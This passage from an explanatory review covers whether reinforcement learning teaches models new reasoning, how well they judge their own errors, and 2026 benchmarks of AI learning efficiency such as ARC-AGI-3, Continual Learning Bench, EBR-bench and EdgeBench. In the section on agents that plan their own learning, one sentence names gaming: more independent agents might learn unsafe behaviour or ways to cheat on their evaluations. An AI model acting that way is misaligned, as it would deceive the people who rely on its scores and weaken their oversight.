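Standard training still often seems to improve only a model's reliability. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a report of practical experience, describes a base model that solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts and a trained version that solved 19. The trained model solved none of the ten problems that the base model had failed to solve, and the team cancelled a longer training run. The team noted that it had not tried ProRL, a much longer and more varied kind of training. ProRL's developers report that it widened the range of problems a model could solve, on puzzles that the base model did badly on.

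*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting how many problems a model can no longer solve after training, as well as its final score. Extra attempts are useful precisely on the problems a model solves only occasionally, so losing these matters to anyone who can make many attempts and check the answers.

As of late 2026, the evidence suggests that whether reinforcement learning helps a model find new solutions depends on the model's existing skills and how it is trained. When a model can already solve the problems, reinforcement learning mostly makes it more reliable. It can add new solutions when the model has the necessary skills and occasionally combines them, or when partial credit or worked examples help the model succeed for the first time. A model that lacks the skills usually needs other training first. Most of these experiments used models with 32 billion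 weights or fewer, so they don't establish a limit on what longer training can do for the largest systems.

### What models know about their own errors

A model that writes out checks of its reasoning may still be poor at detecting mistakes. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) compared what models wrote with their internal activity on arithmetic problems. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) improved their answers by changing which outputs they favoured, while the internal patterns that represent errors in reasoning stayed much the same. So a model may get more answers right without becoming better at recognising its errors, at least in arithmetic.

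External feedback doesn't always help either. In one experiment, Sun and colleagues showed the model which tests its program had failed and let it continue. This sped up learning but made training less stable, and the model often stuck with its original wrong solution.

Open-ended work may be harder still for a model to judge. A simple program can check whether a sum is right, but not whether a research report is good. Training on checkable answers may therefore do little to improve a model's judgement of such work, and a model might stop at its first draft or rate its own report above a better one by a person.

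Conway-Smith writes that metacognition is innate in people, even if it needs training to develop fully, but that engineers must build it into AI explicitly. Gandhi and colleagues' results suggest that engineers don't always have to. Nobody designed Qwen to backtrack in Countdown, but it did so before the reinforcement learning began, presumably because it had learned to from its training text. It may be harder for a model to learn to judge its own work accurately this way.

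### Agents that plan their own learning

In all the training described so far, people choose the problems, the reward and the length of practice. Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, argue that AI agents will need to take over some of these decisions if they are to keep improving. An agent here is a language model that can act, for example by using software tools. They divide the job into three parts:

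- Metacognitive knowledge covers what the agent can do, what a task requires and which ways of learning work.
- Metacognitive planning decides what to learn next and how.
- Metacognitive evaluation judges whether the learning worked and changes later plans.

They call the process extrinsic when people or fixed programs do these jobs and intrinsic when the agent does them. They object to fixed procedures mainly because these stop suiting the task or the agent's level of ability. A routine that works for mathematics may be useless for learning to control a robot, and one that suits a beginner may hold back an expert. An agent can also become better at producing solutions than at judging them, and a routine that relies on its judgements then gradually stops working.

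Liu and van der Schaar's examples differ in how much the agent controls. STaR, a 2022 method, fine-tunes a model on its own reasoning when that reasoning leads to the right answer, but people determine the whole procedure. Voyager, an agent that plays the building game Minecraft, keeps a library of skills it has learned and chooses its next task to suit them. It did better than agents following a curriculum written by experts. But Voyager always learns new skills in the same way and doesn't evaluate whether another way would be better. Liu and van der Schaar acknowledge that a few such cases can't establish their claim, which needs systematic tests. Agents with more independence would also need closer oversight, since they might learn unsafe behaviour or ways to cheat on their evaluations.

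In *Learn Like Humans*, Hou, Gong and colleagues (2026) had a model analyse the questions it got wrong, group them by topic and type, and write advice to add to its instructions. With step-by-step reasoning, the best version of this method raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score from 74.5 to 81.6 per cent on a reading test and from 52.9 to 56.4 per cent on school mathematics. But people designed the error categories and the steps of the procedure, so most of the process was extrinsic in Liu and van der Schaar's sense. The questions used to measure improvement also came from the same tests as those the model had analysed, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was an old model by 2026.

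### How far the comparison with people goes

Palincsar and Brown taught students to question, summarise, clarify and predict, and Gandhi and colleagues taught a model to verify, backtrack, set subgoals and work backwards. Both taught methods rather than answers, and the learners needed to see the habits before practice could strengthen them. Late in its training, Qwen stopped writing out remarks about whether a result was too high and just tried one combination after another. This resembles the change from deliberate to automatic checking in Conway-Smith's theory, though similar behaviour doesn't show that the internal process is the same.

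The model had far more practice than the students. Reciprocal teaching took about twenty half-hour sessions, or ten hours. Chen and colleagues' standard training involved 7,500 problems, with eight attempts at each and twenty passes through the set, for a total of about 1.2 million attempts. The single-attempt score had mostly stopped rising after about 300,000. The model needs more practice partly because it gets only a right-or-wrong signal at the end of each attempt, while the adult working with Charles could see where he was stuck and offer the next word. Sun and colleagues' partial credit was a step towards this kind of help, and their model learned only with it.

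Transfer looks more similar in students and models. The students improved at reading in their science and social studies lessons, but the researchers tested them only on reading tasks. Models applied their skills to longer problems, new combinations and sometimes new settings, but rarely to problems that needed a different strategy. The large average effects in classroom studies come mostly from school subjects, so neither literature shows that learning to monitor one's work improves thinking in general.

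The comparison between models and students fails when we ask what counts as a new ability. Researchers can ask a model the same question 256 times without its remembering any earlier attempt. A student remembers, so researchers can't use the same method to find out what she could occasionally have done before a course. Classroom teaching also often aims to make students more reliable. Getting them to use a habit they already know about can be the whole aim of a lesson, even if it adds nothing to what they could occasionally have done before.

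In reciprocal teaching, students use a failed summary as a sign that they need to reread or ask for help, whereas a model learns to write checks because they tend to come before rewarded answers. These checks may well reveal real errors, as they often do in Countdown, but the reward doesn't require the model to know when it is likely to be wrong. To train that directly, developers would have to reward the model for judging its own work accurately, including on tasks where the answer is hard to check.

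## Puzzle games built to measure how efficiently a system learns

Reinforcement learning can give a model hundreds of thousands of attempts at one kind of problem. To measure skill-acquisition efficiency, Chollet needed tasks that a system could not have practised. In 2019 he published a set of puzzles for this purpose, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1 (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). The ARC Prize Foundation, which he set up with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, has since released two harder versions and runs a yearly competition.

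### Coloured grids with a hidden rule

In one of the public puzzles, the solver sees a few pairs of grids. The first grid in each pair has green lines on a black background. The second is the same, except that some of the black squares are yellow. The solver has to notice that the yellow squares are those completely enclosed by green lines, and then colour in a new grid by the same rule.

Every puzzle has its own rule, and finding it takes only basic ideas about objects and shapes, so stored facts are little help. People solve a typical puzzle in about 30 seconds. The AI system that won a 2020 competition solved about 20 per cent of the puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the best scores were still around 34 per cent in early 2024, although developers had scaled up their language models more than 10,000-fold in the meantime.

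Test-time training then raised the scores. In this method, a program updates its weights on the solved examples of the puzzle it is about to answer. If a puzzle has three solved pairs, the program can hide one answer, train to produce it from the other two pairs, and repeat this with each pair in turn. It can also rotate the grids or swap their colours for more practice. This is an inner loop like MAML's, with a few updates for each new task. The winners of the 2024 competition used test-time training to reach 53.5 per cent. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch on puzzle grids alone, in an hour and a half on one graphics card. It solved 44 per cent of a public set.

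In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored about 76 per cent on the original puzzles, and more than 85 per cent with extra computing, according to Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models*. The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 three months later. Its puzzles look the same but combine several rules, and people need about five minutes for each. The Decoder reported that the 2024 winners' score dropped from 53.5 per cent to 3 per cent on the new puzzles. Language models that answered without extended reasoning scored zero.

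AI systems came close to solving this version in less than two years. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the main advance of 2025 as the refinement loop, in which a system repeatedly revises its solution to a single puzzle using feedback. According to ARC Prize, one such system scored 54 per cent at a cost of $30 per puzzle. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had scored 98.5 per cent on the first version and 95.8 per cent on the second, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

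The foundation doubts that such scores still measure learning. Its paper on the third version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains how a developer could have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. The test puzzles would still be secret, but so close to the practice ones that the model would have little left to learn. The foundation believes that something like this has happened, deliberately or not. As evidence, it cites a Google model that received a puzzle as a grid of numbers, with no mention of ARC or of which number meant which colour. In its reasoning, the model still wrote "green" for 3 and "magenta" for 6, matching ARC's colour code.

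That shows the model's training data included ARC puzzles, which is unsurprising since many are public. It doesn't show how much those puzzles raised the model's score. But under Chollet's definition, practice on a million puzzles counts as experience and lowers a system's efficiency, and the percentage of puzzles solved doesn't account for that practice.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, consists of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a square. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. In a game code-named cd82, for example, one key turns a container and another dips it in paint. The player has to work out both this and the aim, which is to copy a small picture in the top left corner. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine ideas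 from the earlier ones.

The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to avoid any likeness to existing video games. According to AI Engineer's summary of a 2025 conference talk, Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, had argued that Pokémon makes a poor test because models had read about it in training, so nobody could cleanly separate what they learned while playing from what they remembered. The foundation published only 25 of the games. The other 110 are harder and mostly work in different ways, so practising on the public games should be of limited help.

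To find out how well people do, the foundation paid almost 500 members of the public in San Francisco to play games they had never seen. About ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished it, which is why it says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for the 25 public games, which are the easier ones. People finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 per cent, and only 2 of 14 players finished one game, bp35. Someone chosen at random would therefore probably fail most of the games.

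The scoring rewards learning from little experience. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, which leaves out everyone who got stuck. A system's score on a level is then:

level score = (human actions ÷ system's actions)²

If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 scores 25 per cent and one that takes 100 would score 1 per cent. To limit costs, the foundation stops a system once it has taken five times the baseline number of actions. Later levels count for more, and a system gets a little extra credit for beating the baseline. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a system can think for any length of time between them.

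The number of actions includes those used to find out how a level works and those used to carry out the solution. Suppose a level takes 20 moves for someone who already understands it, and the median player takes 50. The median player then uses about 30 moves to learn the level. A system that finishes in 24 moves uses about half as many moves in total as the median player, but it uses only 4 to learn the level instead of 30.

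### From under 1 per cent to 100 per cent

In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of any frontier model, at 0.5 per cent. A system that completed every level using five times as many actions as the baseline would have scored 4 per cent, so the models were mostly failing to complete levels at all.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 games played by two models from that spring. In one, Opus 4.7 won the first level in 37 actions even though it wrongly believed that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing shapes into place, and the model kept its theory and never recovered. Prior knowledge also hindered the models, which often mistook a game for Tetris, Frogger or Breakout and wasted moves applying the rules of those games.

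Scores then rose quickly. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to act.

In the better harness and at maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. The organisers had expected AI to need much more exploration than people even after it could solve the games. Astra worked out the rules of each game and kept track of them in its own shorthand, with entries for the turn number, its position, what it was carrying and which way it was facing.

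The comparison with people has some weaknesses. Participants earned $5 for each game they finished and nothing for saving moves, so they had good reason to press a key just to see what happened. Their action counts may therefore overstate how much experience they needed. Astra was also more expensive, as its run at maximum effort cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 a game, compared with about $13 for each game a person attempted. Still, Astra needed less experience of the games than the typical successful player, which is what the foundation had set out to measure.

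### The effect of the harness

Astra's weights did not change while it played, so anything it learned about a game had to be in its input. In the foundation's Standard harness, the model selects which notes to carry forward, and the software discards the rest of the model's reasoning after each move. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own memory features, which carry the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense a long history instead of cutting it off.

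Under the Standard conditions, a model retains only what it has written on a notepad from one move to the next. The lower score therefore measures both how well the model learns and how well it takes notes. With the notepad alone, Astra scored 17.5 per cent at low reasoning effort and 62.7 per cent at the maximum. With its reasoning preserved, it scored at least 96.7 per cent at every setting, even with extended reasoning switched off. So at the lower settings, Astra lost points mainly because it failed to retain what it had found out.

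Later models show the same gap. The table combines ARC Prize's results with those in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the figures the foundation released on 4 December.

| Model | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |

The choice of harness can change which model ranks first. GPT-6.2 Astra leads when the models use the Provider Adapter, and Claude Fable 5.2 leads when they use the Standard harness.

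Scores are also easy to compare carelessly. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news reports set Astra's 99.9 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like rise is from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent. OpenAI had already shown in July that Sol could reach 38.3 per cent if it kept its reasoning. Sol then also completed all six levels of the game cd82, where no frontier model had passed the first. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3 with 7.8, a fivefold rise. OpenAI's title, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), suggests that the proper comparison is with Sol's official 13.3 per cent on the easier public games.

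Whether the higher scores are fair depends on what a harness adds. Letting a model keep its reasoning gives it no information about the games, and the human players kept their memories too. Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use, and rejects harnesses built for the benchmark. Such a harness can contain its designers' knowledge. Researchers at Duke University built one around three of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of another game, but left it at 0 on bp35.

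Some special harnesses work much more widely. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had existing models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. The models scored about 99 per cent on the public games without any change to their weights. The researchers used a second model to rerun the games that went badly and kept the better score, which somewhat inflates the figure. Even so, the result suggests that models had much of the necessary ability before Astra but didn't show it when working in their usual way.

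So a claim that a model "can learn" needs to describe the model's memory. Astra learns these games more efficiently than most people who complete them when its reasoning is preserved, but it often fails when it has only its own notes. In both cases, it learns within a single game. The test doesn't show whether playing fifty games makes a system quicker at the fifty-first, which is what Harlow measured in his monkeys.

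### Whether the organisers moved the target

Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, greeted the launch with "Welcome to the AGI era". The foundation disagreed. It called Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, because the games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, unlike the real world. Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry's claims, takes a similar view in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. He considers the advance genuine but says nobody yet knows how robust it is.

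A sceptic could accuse the foundation of abandoning its definition of AGI once a machine had met it. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its article on the human players opens with "AGI is here when a system can learn like a human" and presents the players' results as evidence that AGI had not arrived. When Astra overtook those players, the foundation turned to other abilities. Its next test, ARC-AGI-4, should appear in early 2027 and will require systems to create new ideas.

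But the foundation had said all along that a perfect score would not prove AGI. TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026) reported in March, when every model was below 1 per cent, that the foundation already intended to release a new version each year up to the fifth. In 2025 ARC Prize was already describing open-ended innovation as something only humans could do. The foundation also changed one rule in the machines' favour. It originally said that official scores would involve no harness, but it now publishes the Provider Adapter results beside the Standard ones.

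The definition also covers any skill a human can acquire, and 135 games are a tiny sample of those. One studio made all the games, and people can finish most of them within minutes. Learning a trade takes years, with unclear goals and feedback that may come late or be wrong. One sign that Astra's improvement was uneven is that, according to TNW, it scored 61 on a broad index of tests by the company Artificial Analysis, the same as the model it replaced, although its Standard score on ARC-AGI-3 was eight times higher. The index is imperfect evidence because a test of unpractised tasks may not show faster learning, as with Paul's first-day scores, but it doesn't support a claim of large gains everywhere.

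The evidence therefore fits the view that the test was too narrow better than the view that the definition was abandoned. Part of the sceptic's complaint still holds, because creating new ideas is different from learning quickly. Many people who learn well never invent anything important, so failing ARC-AGI-4 won't show that a system learns less efficiently than a person. A test closer to the definition would still measure how much experience a system needs to learn a skill, but would use longer and more varied skills.

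### Counting the experience in training

The action count also leaves out most of a system's experience. Chollet's formula divides by prior knowledge plus experience, but ARC-AGI-3 counts only the experience inside the game. The designers tried to make earlier knowledge irrelevant by inventing new games. That works against a model that has only read about Tetris, but less well against one that has practised on huge numbers of similar games. The foundation acknowledges this risk in its paper and says it will try to discount such gains. But outsiders can't easily tell what a company used in training, and Marcus complains that little is known about how Astra works.

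Counting a model's training experience can change how efficient it looks, but how much depends on how widely the learning carries over. Suppose a developer trained a model on a million generated games with 200 actions in each, or 200 million actions in total. Suppose also that a person needs 400 actions to finish a new game and the model needs 193, about 52 per cent fewer. The model saves 207 actions per game, so it would have to play about 970,000 new games to save as many actions as it used in training. If the training helped only with games like these, the model would be a very inefficient learner. If it also helped with thousands of other tasks, only a small share of the training would count towards each, and the model might be more efficient than the person.

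People don't start from nothing either. A 30-year-old has been awake for about 175,000 hours, many of them spent handling objects and finding her way around, and she was born with a head start from evolution. Chollet would count only what is relevant to the games, and nobody knows how to measure that for a person or a language model.

Systems with very little training give a rough idea of how much further training contributes. Vakde's transformer, which learned only from puzzle grids, solved 7 per cent of the second version's puzzles. Case and Danger's program, described in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, used no neural network and solved 13 per cent of a public set, with about 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle. But they wrote its pattern detectors themselves, so it had more prior knowledge in place of training. Both systems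 scored far below GPT-6.2's 95.8 per cent, but a measure of efficiency would divide their scores by far less experience.

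## AI systems that practise the same kind of task repeatedly

ARC-AGI-3 measures how quickly a system works out one new game, but most jobs involve doing the same kinds of task repeatedly. A new accountant handles the same kind of case week after week, and her employer expects her to get better at it. Three benchmarks from 2026 test whether AI systems improve in this way. Two of them also try to separate how much a system improves with practice from how well it performs at the start.

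### Forty questions about an unfamiliar database

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, gave AI systems six series of related tasks. In one series, the system answers 40 questions about a database of Amazon product reviews with cryptic labels. A column called "vrf", for example, marks verified purchases. Prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for office products and musical instruments. The system can run up to 15 exploratory queries before it answers each question. A wrong answer earns nothing, and a right one earns:

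reward = 1 − (queries used ÷ 15)

Suppose a system is asked how many verified purchases there were in electronics. A system that remembers the right table and column from earlier questions needs one query and scores 0.93, while one starting afresh needs two or three and scores 0.87 or 0.80. After question 20, electronics gets a new column with updated prices, but the old column stays, so a query that used to be right still runs but now gives the wrong answer.

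The other five series consist of 90 scans of radio signals, 19 bug fixes in two software projects, 20 rounds of data from studies of an invented disease, 120 hands of poker against opponents with fixed habits, and 12 yearly sales forecasts for a furniture retailer. Each series has a hidden structure that a system can discover and reuse. Snorkel AI, a company that helped to build the benchmark, points out that without this structure there might be no reason to expect improvement.

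Every system does each task twice, once with its memory of the earlier tasks and once without. The gain is the difference:

gain = reward with memory − reward without memory

A system that already does well without memory has less room to improve, so Asawa and colleagues also divide by the room available:

normalised gain = (reward with memory − reward without) ÷ (maximum reward − reward without)

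Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 22.05 out of 40 on the database questions with memory and 8.20 without. With memory, it gained 13.85 of the 31.80 points it could have gained, a normalised gain of 43.6 per cent.

### Full histories and written notes

The systems stored their experience in different ways. The simplest method, plain in-context learning, kept the whole history of earlier tasks in the model's input. With a notepad, the model wrote notes that the software added to its input at the next step. Mem0 automatically extracted facts and retrieved the ten that seemed most relevant, while ACE updated a playbook after each task. The coding agents Claude Code and Codex kept one long conversation and summarised it as it grew. The table shows the average normalised gain over the six series for three of the models.

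| Kind of memory | GPT-5.4 (%) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (%) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history | 20.1 | 25.4 | 6.2 |
| Mem0 | 20.2 | – | – |
| Coding agent | 14.6 | 23.9 | – |
| ACE | 8.6 | – | – |
| Notepad | 7.8 | 18.2 | 9.4 |

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history, gained 25.4 per cent. Asawa and colleagues concluded that plain in-context learning outperforms dedicated memory systems. That is true of most of these comparisons, but Mem0 matched in-context learning on gain, with a lower average reward, and Gemini did slightly better with a notepad. The margins of error are wide, and they leave out some of the uncertainty because each system did the tasks without memory only once. On the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, Claude Code and plain Sonnet both gained 24.1 per cent.

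No system could capture all of the available room for improvement, so capturing a quarter of it is less disappointing than it sounds. A perfect score on the database series would require answering even the first question without any queries. However, the series are short enough that a complete record of 40 questions may fit in a model's input. Dedicated memory systems are meant for much longer records, such as two years of work, which would not fit.

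The system that learned the most did not always perform best. With a notepad, Sonnet gained more than twice as much from memory as GPT-5.4 did, but its average reward was no higher.

Memory could also make results worse. Sonnet won 317 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) over the 120 poker hands without memory, but only 115 with a notepad. Yet with a notepad, the same model made the best sales forecasts of any system, scoring 10.1 out of 12 compared with 4.3 without memory. In the sales series, the agent could keep its files from year to year, including forecasting programs it had written, so it did not have to rely on notes alone.

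In one sales run, an agent learned the wrong lesson because it reacted to the latest result instead of combining it with everything it had already seen. The agent decided that it had overestimated demand for a king-size bed frame in New York, so it forecast sales of about 230 a year for the next five years. A year later it decided that it had underestimated demand, and forecast a rise from 321 to 580.

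### A board game played thirty times

EBR-bench tests repeated practice at *Earthborne Rangers*, a card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. The research group Epoch AI chose the game because it is obscure enough that models probably don't know it from training. The benchmark uses only the opening part of the game, which takes an experienced player two to four hours and offers 21 objectives.

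Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (1 July 2026) gave the first results. Three models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, played the game up to 30 times. They had the rulebook and a card database, could take notes, and knew that only the last fifth of their games would count. None of them improved, and all stayed far below an experienced player's 20 objectives. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 outscored models from a year earlier, but only because they started higher.

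The models repeatedly made the basic mistake of losing cards too quickly. A player's deck serves as both health and time, because "fatigue" removes cards and the day ends when they run out. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round and gets about 15 rounds in a day, while random play takes 3.5 and allows about 5. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both took 2.1, so they got fewer than 8 rounds, and they didn't learn to do better.

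The models also explored too little. Players build their own deck before each game, and the best decks may allow twice the score of the worst. A coarse classification gives 32 types of deck, but some models used only one type in all their practice games. The older Claude Opus 4.1 tried at least four times as many decks as Opus 4.8.

Epoch AI then gave the models an experienced player's advice. They completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, so poor note-taking wasn't their only problem. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more, which suggests that the models were better at following a plan than at applying general advice.

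### How people did, and one powerful card

Between mid-July and mid-August, Epoch AI paid 15 people, recruited through its staff's personal and professional networks, to learn the game through a similar text interface. Two dropped out early. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, participants could play up to ten games, of which the last two counted, and earned a bonus for reaching 10 objectives and another for reaching 15. The best participant completed all 21 objectives.

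Epoch AI calculates a person's learning score by subtracting their better score in the first two games from their better score in the last two. For models it uses a cleaner comparison between two copies, one that plays ten games and another that plays only two and knows that both count. The learning score is the first copy's better score in its last two games minus the second copy's better score. This comparison is impossible with people, because they can't forget the game and start again. People's learning scores may be a little too high because they knew their early games didn't count, although their transcripts show them making an earnest effort from the beginning.

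OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, did far better than any earlier model. According to *Benjamin Ou*, Epoch AI's page on a researcher who works on the benchmark, it got a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which let a player bypass much of the game's fatigue and travel. Earlier models had used the card without identifying how powerful it was, and the best human player had also relied on it.

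On 22 September Epoch AI banned the card, because it wanted to measure broad learning rather than whether a model could find "one weird trick". In its tests, several other leading models scored nearly the same with and without the card. The ban is reasonable, but practice is also supposed to help players find unexpectedly strong strategies. The human players competed before the ban, so the top human score comes from an easier version of the game than new models play.

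We also can't tell from Astra's perfect scores how much it learned. A model that noticed the card's power while reading the card database would do just as well in its first game as in its tenth. Epoch AI reports that, without the card, leading models now score above the median person on average and occasionally match the best.

### The audit and the autumn results

A long game doesn't fit in a model's input. On the standard setting, when the record of the game reaches 250,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the software replaces it with a summary. This step, called compaction, happens several times in each game, so a model can carry forward only what is in the summary or in its notes.

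In July, Epoch AI had an outside organisation, Generality Labs, audit the benchmark. The auditors praised the game as a test but concluded that the set-up "frustrates and weakens itself through under-eliciting", meaning it failed to bring out what the models could do. The models left contradictions in their notes, which they filled with anecdotes instead of long-term strategies. The auditors suggested making the models reorganise their notes regularly, warning them before each compaction, and giving them many more games.

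Epoch AI declined to help the models with the notes or the compaction, because it wants to know whether they can manage their own memory. It tried 18 games instead of 10, but the extra games made little difference and cost a lot. The auditors also wanted a comparison to isolate the effect of memory. The learning score only partly does this, because the model that plays two games can also take notes.

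Both sides have a point, because a company that buys a model wants to know how it performs without special help, while someone asking what the model could learn needs to know the best it can do. These two results can differ greatly. At the lower of two compaction thresholds that Epoch AI compared, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher, or nearly three objectives, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower.

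At the time of the audit, the models' learning scores were zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 was completing five more objectives in one experimental setting after ten games than after two, and other leading models were gaining two or three. Epoch AI also observed that stronger models took better notes.

In late 2026, Ou, from the same group, reported in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten games. It is not obvious how this fits with Opus 5.5's five objectives, but "first" may refer to the standard setting, and Opus 5.5 may have needed a different one. Either way, July's main finding, that models don't get better at this game with practice, held for only a few months.

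### Twelve hours on one job

*EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's research team Seed, measures how much an AI agent improves while working on a single long task. Its 134 tasks cover science, software, optimisation, office work, formal mathematics and games, and agents get at least 12 hours for each. Human experts spent an average of 57 hours per task. ByteDance Seed (2026) describes the work as a loop in which the agent attempts a solution, observes what happens, analyses the feedback and tries something better.

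The agent gets feedback by running its own tests, which it can do any number of times, and by submitting its work to a judge that checks it against hidden cases. The software also scores the work at regular intervals without showing the agent the result, so the researchers can see progress between submissions.

Five models each did every task three times. Progress on individual tasks was irregular, with long plateaus and sudden jumps, but the average over all the tasks followed a smooth curve:

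S(t) = S_max ÷ (1 + (t_mid ÷ t)^β)

S(t) is the best score the agent has reached after t hours. S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time the agent takes to get halfway to it, and β controls how steeply the score rises. In an invented example with β set to 1 for both models, Model A has a ceiling of 60 and gets halfway in 2 hours, while Model B has a ceiling of 80 and takes 6 hours.

| Hours | Model A | Model B |
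|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 11.4 |
| 2 | 30.0 | 20.0 |
| 6 | 45.0 | 40.0 |
| 12 | 51.4 | 53.3 |
| 24 | 55.4 | 64.0 |

Model A approaches its ceiling faster, but Model B overtakes it after ten hours, much as Paul overtook Nora.

When fitted to only the first six and a half hours, the curve predicted each model's average for the remaining hours with a typical error of less than one point out of 100. It also fitted longer runs of up to 72 hours. But three other S-shaped curves fitted nearly as well, with typical errors of about 0.40 points compared with 0.39 for this one, so the fit alone doesn't establish that this formula is the right one.

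The researchers offer a theory of why it has this shape. They picture each task as a network of small achievements, in which each one the agent unlocks makes others easier to reach. If every achievement helps equally with every other, the rate of progress depends on the share x that the agent has already unlocked:

rate of progress = β × x × (1 − x)

Progress is slow at the start because there is little to build on, and slow near the end because there is little left to find. With β at 1, the rate is 0.09 when x is 10 per cent, 0.25 at half, and 0.09 again at 90 per cent. If time is on a logarithmic scale, so that each doubling counts as an equal step, this rule produces exactly the curve above. The rule explains the average well, but a real task could have bottlenecks that hold up everything after them, which would explain the plateaus.

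A rising curve does not prove that the agent is learning, however. S(t) records the best score so far, so it can never fall. As with pass@k, extra attempts can raise it even if the agent learns nothing. The score can also rise over several hours because a large program takes that long to write, even for someone who already knows how. A better test of learning is to compare one continuous run with a series of fresh starts. *EdgeBench* reports that continuous runs did better, so at least part of the improvement came from using what the agent had found out.

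The most quoted result is that learning speed has doubled about every three months among leading models released since September 2025. At that rate it would rise eightfold in nine months, but the period is short for projecting a trend. The curve also measures learning time in hours rather than attempts, and a model that writes twice as fast, or already knows more about a subject, will reach a given score sooner. Skill-acquisition efficiency, in Chollet's sense, could therefore be improving much more slowly than the estimate suggests.

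### Where the learning is stored

An agent can keep what it learns in its input, in notes and other files, or in its weights. The choice affects what survives when the input grows too long or the agent restarts.

| Where it is stored | After compaction | After a fresh start |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Only what the summary includes | Lost |
| Notes and files | Kept | Kept if someone passes on the files |
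| Weights | Kept | Kept |

An agent's notes can remain available after the input is gone, but the agent must decide what to write down before it knows what it will need, and must later recognise that a note applies.

In the disease studies from Continual Learning Bench, one agent had seen details of several variables in earlier studies. When it reached a study that lacked them, it assumed that the patient groups defined by those variables belonged to another project. It still had the relevant information but didn't use it. It submitted the same survival estimates for 28 of the 36 groups and earned almost nothing.

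Weights are the most durable store and the hardest to change safely, since training on new material can damage older skills. *Deep Continual Learning in the Foundation Model Era*, by Kanan, Mundt and colleagues, reports on a seminar where 23 researchers discussed how to keep training large models as new material arrives, focusing mainly on the difficulties. Continual Learning Bench has not yet tested any system that learns by updating its weights, and the agents in EBR-bench rely on summaries and notes. So when a model improves on these benchmarks, its weights stay the same, and without its notes it would start again as a beginner.

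That makes the learning unlike a person's, but it has some practical advantages. Someone can read an agent's notes, correct a mistake in them, or give them to many other copies of the model.

### Rewarding improvement from one attempt to the next

Standard reinforcement learning scores each attempt separately, so a model gets no reward for learning something useful from a failed attempt. RL² and the Adaptive Agent instead learned to maximise their total reward over a series of attempts, which made exploration worthwhile.

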